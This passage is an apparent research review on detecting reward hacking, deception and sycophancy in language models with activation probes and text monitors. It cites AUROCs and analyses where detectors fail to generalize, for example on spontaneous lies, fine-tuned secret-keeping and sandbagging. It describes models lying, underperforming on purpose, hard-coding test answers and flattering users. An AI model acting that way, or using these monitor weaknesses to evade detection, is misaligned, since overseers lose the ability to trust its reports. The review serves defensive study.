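Researchers can also avoid the problem by using detectors that don't learn from examples of hacks, such as a text monitor that follows written instructions. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for hacking in coding environments. The monitor worked far better when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it read only the actions and outputs, so its success depends partly on what the model writes about its hacks.

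In *Is it Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measure a model's effort by cutting off its reasoning at different points, forcing it to answer, and estimating the reward it would get. A model that uses a loophole can often get the reward after very little reasoning, while solving the task honestly usually takes more, so the area under the curve of reward against reasoning length tends to be larger for hacks. This method outperformed the strongest text monitor in their math tests by more than 65%, and it also found previously unknown loopholes during training.

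The measure detects hacks by how little reasoning they need. It does not depend on the wording of a confession or the form of an exploit, so it can work on new types of hack without new examples. But needing little reasoning is only a correlate of reward hacking. An honest answer to an easy question also needs little reasoning, and some hacks save no effort, such as when an agent pads its order list with extra orders and completes them all correctly.

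## What do deception detectors show about generalizing to new types?

Researchers have tested deception detectors on many more kinds of misbehavior than they have reward hacking detectors, so the results give some idea of how a reward hacking detector might handle a new type of exploit. The same deception detector can identify one new kind of lie almost perfectly but give lies of another kind lower deception scores than honest statements.

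### A probe built from two instructions

The best-known design is the instruction-pair probe, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's response under both prompts, then train a logistic probe to identify from the activations which prompt preceded the statement. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe trains on partial statements. For example, "The blue whale is the" does not reveal whether the full statement will be true.

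Using identical responses in both classes removes one lexical confound. But the label comes from the instruction, so the probe may learn either an intention to deceive or just a trace that the words "deceptive person" leave on later tokens.

The probe nevertheless transferred well, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model hides insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, neither of which looks much like reciting facts about whales. But it also raised false alarms on honest answers, fiction and role-play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes a case in which a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX, the model told the truth, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The paper suggests that the probe may treat telling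 the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

The original study also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that this result could be reproduced only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the mistake fixed, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The fix doesn't change the AUROCs, because they don't depend on the threshold.

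### The same recipe on ten datasets

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues) rebuilt the probe for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets in which the model lies for different reasons, such as to follow an instruction, play a role, yield to social pressure or prevent harm. The AUROC was 0.984 when the model had to convince someone of a false claim, 0.518 when it underperformed on purpose, and 0.374 when it lied about facts under pressure.

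The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC across the 2,000 probes. The layer explained only 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each choice varied, and the Gemma experiment tried only three layers, so they don't prove that the layer is unimportant.

To find better instruction pairs, the researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 34 general variations on honesty and dishonesty, plus 16 pairs that each describe one type of deception. In a pair about concealment, for example, the honest prompt instructs the model to be transparent about the basis for its claims, and the dishonest one instructs it to hide how it knows things.

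| Detector | How the researchers chose or trained it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The original instruction pair | 0.689 on average |
| Best single probe | Best average on small samples from three of the ten datasets | 0.721 on average |
| Best type-specific probe | Picked separately for each dataset, using its test results | 0.797 on average |
| Probe trained on the dataset itself | 80% of the dataset for training, 20% for testing | At least 0.993 on nine of ten |

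The last row gives results from the ordinary test of a detector, on held-out examples. Those scores show that the activations contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers in nearly every dataset, so missing information can't explain the weak results in the other rows. But a developer with only one of these datasets would have reported a nearly perfect detector, without knowing that a new kind of lie might lower the AUROC to 0.7 or below chance.

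The table doesn't measure a generalization gap exactly, because the baseline was trained on recited facts rather than on nine of the ten datasets. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison using Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a probe on each of six datasets and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.983 on a probe's own dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below chance.

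### One detector or several

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is several different things, and that developers should decide which kinds worry them and build a probe for each. Their main evidence is the rise from 0.689 to 0.797.

Some of that rise comes from choosing the best probes after seeing the results. One of the ten datasets has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 probes were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about 0.13 above its true AUROC. The actual inflation is smaller because the probes all score the same responses, which correlates their errors. The researchers checked for inflation by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and ranking the probes again on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, against 6% by chance, so many of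 the differences between probes are real.

But choosing this way requires labeled examples of the deception in question, which nobody has for a type that hasn't turned up yet. In a fairer test, the researchers named the type in advance. They generated responses for each of the 16 types and checked whether the probe built for that type was among the best at detecting it. It ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the baseline in 12. This is limited evidence for specialized probes, because the test responses came from prompts that asked for the same 16 behaviors in different wording.

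The other results suggest that the probes share a signal. Many probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, including probes for other types of deception. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of about 0.85. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes partly capture a common intent to deceive.

A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Suppose deception of type t shifts the activations by s + v_t, where s is the same for every type and v_t is specific to one. Let all these vectors have the same length and be at right angles to each other, and let activations vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A difference-in-means direction built from k types contains s plus the average of k specific parts. On a new type, it separates the average deceptive response from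 the average honest one by

separation = |s| / √(1 + 1/k)

and the AUROC is the normal probability of a value below separation / √2. If |s| is 2.12, the results are:

| Types used to build the detector | AUROC on a new type |
|---|---|
| 1 other type | 0.86 |
| 5 other types | 0.91 |
| 20 other types | 0.93 |
| The new type itself | 0.98 |

These numbers are invented, but they make the disagreement more precise. A general detector improves as the training types become more varied, with diminishing returns, and a matched detector still performs better because it also uses v_t. Which detector to build depends on how long s is compared with the specific parts, and on whether the developer can name the type in advance. The model doesn't determine what s represents, so if every dataset uses a system prompt to produce its lies, s could include a trace of that prompt.

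Real data partly support the benefit of variety. Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on five datasets together had an average AUROC of 0.850 on the sixth, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one. But when they built a different kind of detector from role-play, the version that used more varied questions did slightly worse than the one that used the best single family of questions (0.881 against 0.911).

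Cooney and colleagues trained probes on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues and evaluated them on a new test of prompted lying. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. The median across the models they tested fell from 0.84 with the original training data to 0.81 with the varied data. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. Training on a wider range of instructions therefore does not reliably produce a more general probe.

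### Which kinds of variety help

Varying the style of the training text seems to help deception probes generalize a great deal. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style changed. A summary on the website Paper Notes gives the 27B model's average over eight styles, including pirate talk and sarcasm, as 0.485, which is no better than guessing. When Kumar added varied styles to the training data, the average on styles left out of training was between 0.979 and 0.983 for the 4B and 27B models.

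The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these lies, but the first probe relied on features that a change of style disrupts. But a new style is a much smaller change than a new type of deception, and Kumar's probes transferred poorly between types.

Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, because a single component of the activations gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. That conclusion can't be quite right within one dataset, because a linear probe scores a response by projecting its activations onto one direction, and Kumar's linear probes were nearly perfect. The failed transfers are better evidence that no single direction found so far works for every kind of deception.

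*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* comes closest to testing whether probes learn concepts or surface tokens. The researchers split the activations into components and showed a language model the examples that activate each one most and least. The model then judged whether the component seemed to capture deception in a form that would transfer. The paper reports that a new probe restricted to the highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable choice of components on an insider-trading test, and 25% on deliberate underperformance. The components that ordinary probes weight most heavily appear to encode surface features of the training source, even though components that encode the same contrast more abstractly, and transfer better, are also available to the probe.

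### When lying means obeying

A probe's score can also track whether a response follows instructions instead of whether it is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of this, in which a prompt asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to answer in square brackets. One response is "(13)", which is true but ignores the format, and the other is "[11]", which is false but follows it. A truth detector should rate the first as more truthful. On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe except one had an AUROC below 0.4, which means they mostly rated the false answer as more truthful. The exception seems to rank true and false answers backwards in general, since it scored close to 0 on another of the paper's tests.

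The researchers found the same weakness in role-play. They had models answer factual questions as themselves and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first version of the test, false answers always came with a character prompt and true answers with an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second version, the researchers placed both answers under the same character prompt:

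| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts under honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false answers to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false facts, including cases where the prompt demands a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 |

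The two probes that held up were trained on data in which the prompt did not reveal the label. The last one, the researchers' own, used a small set of simple statements about cities, translations and chemical elements, but the set includes questions for which obeying instructions means lying. This probe also scored at least 0.900 in both versions of the test on two Gemma models.

This is probably the best argument for a single general detector, at least for false statements. It suggests that shortcuts in the training data cause some of the failures that look like evidence for many kinds of deception. But the researchers designed the probe to avoid the shortcuts they then tested for, and other shortcuts probably exist. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their shortcut tests but only 0.171 under the shared character prompt.

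Researchers also disagree about whether a probe should flag falsehoods a model tells while role-playing. Natarajan and colleagues count it as a false alarm when a probe flags harmless role-play. von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag falsehoods even in role-play, because a user may believe them. A probe could therefore improve by one standard while getting worse by the other.

### Lies and honest answers in identical words

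Al Zami and colleagues used an unusually strict control for wording. In one dataset, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, though earlier tests showed that it does. Nearly all the lies are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without access to activations. One of their detectors worked much like that check, flagging 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials, and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

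The researchers then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama 3.3 70B, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. Their three main detectors, built by comparing deceptive and honest role-play, had AUROCs of about 0.71 to 0.72, but the top 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733 on the same replies. Random directions could score this high because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions.

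A detector built from the definition of a lie did better. The researchers had Claude Opus write 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial after each question and used the difference in average activations between the two sets as the detector's direction. A denial is a lie only if the model knows the answer, and the direction is meant to capture that knowledge. It scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, both above the range of random directions. It passed narrowly on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

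### Lies nobody asked for

Most of these detectors are trained on lies the model was instructed to tell, which raises the same problem as staged hacks. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt contained a scenario, a fact and a question about the fact. Some prompts included an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Others had no such instruction, only a reason to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether the model's answer was deceptive.

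| Probe learned from | AUROC on instructed deception | AUROC on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Detectors trained on spontaneous deception performed almost as well on instructed deception, but performance dropped noticeably when detectors trained on instructed deception were tested on spontaneous deception. The true drop may be larger, because the 0.918 score comes from the token position that happened to work best for that transfer.

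We would roughly expect this if an instruction to deceive leaves its own trace in the activations, as in the earlier example of staged hacks. Luikham offers two other explanations. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so that a probe has to learn something more general, or its noisier labels may make the probe less likely to rely on quirks of the setting. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, so they overlapped substantially but were far from identical.

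Identifying the type of deception transferred much less well than detecting deception. One probe was trained on instructed examples to distinguish made-up claims, omissions and honest answers. It correctly classified 99.5% of honest answers, but only 16% of spontaneous made-up claims and 39% of spontaneous omissions. All these results come from one model and from scenarios written by GPT-5 mini.

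*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a more worrying result. Its detector had an overall AUROC of 0.94 on an 8B Llama model and 0.98 on a 70B one. These figures pool two kinds of lie. The detector separated lies the model was prompted to tell from honest answers almost perfectly, but at its normal threshold it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies in the 8B model and 2% in the 70B model. The paper does not consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies it missed were subtle. That may be so, but developers most need a detector for subtle lies.

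Cooney and colleagues did what few studies do and separated the effect of staging lies with a prompt from the effect of a new type of lie. They fine-tuned models to have a secret and deny it, for example by assuming that every user is female while claiming not to know the user's gender. On these and similar models, the instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, down from 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies. The drop was due to the kind of lie, because the probe was also at chance when the researchers prompted an unmodified model to keep the same secret about gender. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on this prompted version and did much worse on the fine-tuned models, so the training seems to matter for that probe.

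### What carries over to reward hacking

The lessons about training data should carry over best to reward hacking, because they are about how probes learn from labels, not about lying. Varied styles should help for the same reason they helped Kumar, and they are easy to add. Given Luikham's results, developers should probably include hacks that arose without prompting in the training data, even if they have only a few.

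Just as deception probes can confuse honesty with obedience, a reward hacking probe might learn to detect rule-breaking, because many hacks break an explicit rule, such as an instruction not to edit the tests. It would then miss an agent that was told to "make the tests pass" and did so by hard-coding the answers. It would help to train the probe on examples where the hack follows the literal instruction and the honest solution doesn't, much as the wrong-answer questions helped von Klinski and colleagues.

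It is much less clear that a shared signal for deception would detect reward hacking. An agent that hard-codes the expected outputs and says so in a comment has hacked without lying, and a model that lies to spare someone's feelings has not gamed any score. The two overlap when an agent presents a hack as real work. This partial overlap may be why Wong and colleagues' deception probe did fairly well on overwritten tests but was still a weak monitor. Exploit types could also have less in common than types of lie do. In every lie, the model says something it believes is false, whereas exiting early and padding a task list are alike only in their effect on a score.

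Reward hacking is in one respect easier to study than lying, because many types of exploit can be labeled more reliably. To label a lie, researchers have to establish what the model believes, and as Cooney and colleagues point out, that already requires a kind of lie detection. They kept only lies in which the model's reasoning revealed its real belief, which gave an advantage to the text monitor that read this reasoning. In contrast, researchers can often check whether a hard-coded function works by running it on new inputs, without establishing what the model believed.

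Setting a strict threshold is likely to be just as hard for reward hacking detectors as for deception detectors. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of agents using tools, which are closer to the setting of most reward hacking than a question and an answer. The probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with such claims when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. A long run has many turns, so even the stricter threshold could produce several false alarms per run.

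## What do sycophancy detectors show about separating a behavior from its look?

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model may accept a user's false claim, adopt the user's opinion, praise the user, or overrate the user's work. Accepting a false claim is the most useful form for this question, because agreeing with a user who is wrong can look just like agreeing with a user who is right. Researchers can therefore vary the behavior and its look separately.

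Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, did this with arithmetic and simple facts. In one example, a user says what they believe 18 − 12 is and asks what the model believes. The right answer is 6, so there are four cases:

| | User believes 5 | User believes 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers 5 | Sycophantic agreement | Incorrect disagreement |
| Model answers 6 | Correct disagreement | Genuine agreement |

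A detector that responds only to agreement can't distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. A detector that responds only to wrong answers can't distinguish sycophantic agreement from incorrect disagreement, because the model's reply is identical word for word in both cases. If the four cases are equally common, each detector has an AUROC of (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83 for sycophantic agreement, because it ranks that case above two of the others and ties it with the third. To score higher, a detector must use both whether the model agreed and whether its answer was wrong.

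A linear probe can combine agreement and a wrong answer by adding them. If each adds 1 to the score, sycophantic agreement gets 2 and every other case gets 1 or 0. This is a fair way to detect the behavior as the study defines it, but it doesn't show why the model agreed. Because a model that doesn't know the answer may agree in good faith, Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when no user had stated a belief.

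### The same words with different activations

Vennemeyer and colleagues built difference-in-means directions for each behavior in Qwen3-30B. The AUROC for telling sycophantic from genuine agreement was only about 0.6 to 0.8 in early layers but exceeded 0.97 in the middle layers. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern. Its early layers identified 99.8% of disagreements but sorted agreements into sycophantic and genuine with only 53% accuracy, which rose to 93% in late layers.

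A probe on an early layer would therefore mostly detect agreement, but it would still score very well on a test set where every honest reply disagreed with the user.

The result for later layers shows that a model's activations can differ even when its words are the same. However, the researchers supplied the replies, and the model almost never agreed with a false claim on these questions when it wrote its own. Some of the difference between the two kinds of agreement may therefore come from giving the model a reply it would rarely have written.

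In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used the same data to test whether sycophancy probes work on a new subject. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on cities, translations, companies and general claims, then tested them on arithmetic. The best probe's AUROC fell from 0.976 on the training subjects to 0.879 on arithmetic, and its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 20%.

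Genuine agreements made up 29% of the honest training examples. If the test had the same share, a detector that only noticed agreement would have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.855, which isn't far below 0.879. But it would catch only about 3% of sycophantic replies at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the probe probably used something else as well. It could have detected wrong answers, because every honest example was a correct answer. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for the agreement shortcut, and suggest testing the probes on sycophantic against genuine agreement. Adding incorrect disagreements would test for the wrong-answer shortcut.

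A direction built by comparing agreement with disagreement has the same weakness. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built one for Llama-3-8B and used it to make the model less agreeable. To test its effects, Buchan presented both sides of each topic. A model that agrees that cats are better than dogs, and also that dogs are better than cats, is probably going along with the user. Steering reduced this kind of agreement by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. An evaluation that used only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model rarely agreed with them even without steering.

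Buchan also found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different parts of the activation space, but the direction overlapped with both almost equally. This suggests that the model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement even though the direction does not. The separation may partly reflect topic, however, since the sycophantic cases were mostly about matters of taste and the factual ones about science. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same questions for both.

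### From one form of sycophancy to another

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* comes closest to a leave-one-type-out test. In its factual conversations, the model first corrects a false claim, the user pushes back, and the model either gives in or holds firm. In its opinion conversations, the model starts from a neutral position and may end up endorsing the user's view. The researchers trained a probe on each form and tested it on both:

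| Model | Tested on | AUROC, trained on the same form | AUROC, trained on the other form | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The paper concludes that Gemma represents giving in on facts and giving in on opinions in much the same way, while Llama represents them differently. But each model wrote its own final replies, so Gemma may have used more similar wording in the two cases than Llama did. Testing the paper's word counter across the two forms would show how much of Gemma's transfer it can match.

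Even in Llama, the model where neither probe transferred well, a probe trained on half of each dataset had an AUROC of 0.92 on both forms. A single linear probe can therefore detect both forms, but it needed training examples of both.

The pressure that leads a model to give in can matter too. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, trained a probe on conversations in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by saying "I believe the answer is" and naming an option. They then tested it without retraining:

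| Test | AUROC | Accuracy at the original threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The same suggestions, reworded | 1.000 | 99% to 100% |
| User objects after the model has answered | 0.79 to 0.82 | 50% to 51% |
| User gives an argument for the wrong answer | 0.75 to 0.80 | 52% |

The first row includes questions from a dataset not used in training. A developer who tested only new wordings and new questions would have called this probe perfect. With new kinds of pressure, it still ranked replies fairly well, but its threshold was useless. The change of format may explain part of the drop, because the new kinds of pressure came in a second turn and the training conversations had only one.

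In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on each of five sycophancy datasets and tested them on the others. The datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Three of the five datasets came from the same benchmark, so the clusters may partly reflect where the data came from. The test sets were small, with 22 to 40 examples each.

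Probes transferred better between the clusters when Mahadik and Skapars trained them on three numbers instead of the full activations. These numbers measured how the activations lined up with the main differences between personas such as a flatterer, a yes-man, a skeptic and a blunt advisor. The two clusters therefore seem to share a signal that ordinary probes did not detect.

A control in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) tests whether a probe for three modes of sycophancy recognizes only the persona prompts used in its training. The researchers wrote 80 new scenarios without such prompts and report that the probe still transferred. The probe is therefore unlikely to be detecting only the persona prompts, but each mode had its own scenarios, so it could still have used cues in the situations described.

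### Lies told to please

Since a sycophantic model says something it would otherwise reject, one might expect a lie detector to catch it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with science and math questions that the model had first answered without a user's opinion. They kept cases where the model changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise, and paired each with a case where the same user preferred the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the user in both.

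Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements detected sycophantic lies with AUROCs of only 0.62 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.59 on an 8B Llama model. The AUROC was 0.74 on the 70B model's base version, which had not been trained to be an assistant. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies. As with factual and opinion sycophancy, a shared direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly.

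*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) disputes the idea that sycophancy and lying use separate mechanisms. It reports an AUROC of 0.83 on a Gemma model for a probe limited to a small part of the activation space that the two behaviors share. It says ordinary probes transfer less well because of features that the behaviors don't share. The two results are compatible, because a probe can miss a common signal when its training data offers easier cues.

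Whether activations or text better predict sycophancy seems to depend on the model. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), activation probes beat text classifiers by 15.2% on an 8B Llama model but lost to them by 8.7% on Falcon-H1R. The paper argues that vocabulary is not a confound, because searching for the word "user" predicts sycophancy barely better than chance. That test rules out only one word, and the Falcon result suggests that other wording predicts sycophancy better than the probe does.

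### Would a probe for agreement notice praise?

A detector for one kind of sycophancy probably wouldn't detect another kind very well, although the evidence is thin and mostly indirect. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared their directions for agreement and praise but didn't test whether one could detect the other. The cosine similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Steering one behavior also had little effect on the others. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average, and changed the rates of the other two behaviors by at most 1.0 point.

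Suppose the praise direction detects praise with an AUROC of 0.97 and activations vary equally in every direction. An agreement direction with a cosine of 0.2 to the praise direction would then keep a fifth of the separation and detect praise with an AUROC of about 0.65. This is only a rough guide, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while a version that accounts for these differences explained 98%.

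The praise direction may also respond mainly to wording. Vennemeyer and colleagues added remarks such as "You are brilliant" to the replies and treated all such praise as sycophantic, because there is no objective way to decide when praise is deserved. They included near misses, such as "You are not exceptional", so the direction can't depend on a few flattering adjectives alone. But without examples of deserved praise, they could not separate the behavior from its look the way they had for agreement. The low cosine might therefore reflect the difference between detecting false agreement and detecting a compliment.

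Shapira and colleagues zeroed out 1,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B that supported factual sycophancy. On new questions with familiar wording, the model gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Its rate of overly positive feedback on users' work hardly changed, from 49.4% to 49.9%. Giving in on facts and overrating someone's work therefore seem to have at least partly different causes.

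If an agreement probe does miss praise, a single detector for all reward hacking would be hard to build. Agreement and praise are both ways of winning over the same human rater, and hard-coding and early exits have even less in common. A general detector may still be possible, since probes trained on several forms together did well on each of them, but we couldn't safely assume that it would catch an exploit type missing from its training.

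### Is flattery really gaming?

One objection is that sycophancy is a much weaker case of gaming than tampering with a grader, because the model only says something the user likes and doesn't change the measurement, as an agent does when it edits a test. Researchers call sycophancy "social reward hacking" because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and training on those ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. But a model can keep a habit that training rewarded without trying to win approval in a particular conversation.

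Shapira and colleagues tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, to see whether approval matters. They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief swayed the models about equally in both cases. This is only moderate evidence against a deliberate attempt to please, because both sets of instructions said that the score depended only on factual correctness. A habit left over from training would produce the same result.

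The models also accepted false claims from other sources, and a credible source swayed them more than the user did. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a trustworthy source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. In two smaller models, 30% to 39% of the weights that supported sycophancy also turned up in a separate search for weights that support accepting claims from reliable sources. A sycophancy probe might therefore detect that the model has accepted a claim from its prompt, whoever made it. Attributing the same false claim to a textbook would test this, but the four cases in the arithmetic example don't include that test.

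The objection therefore has some force. If factual sycophancy is partly a failure to weigh evidence, it may have little in common with praise, and poor transfer between the two is weaker evidence about exploits plainly aimed at a score. Sycophancy is more comparable to hacks that look like ordinary work, such as Kezendirane's padded order list. The extra orders are a hack only if the user didn't ask for them, just as "I think 18 − 12 = 5" is sycophantic only if the user said 5 first.
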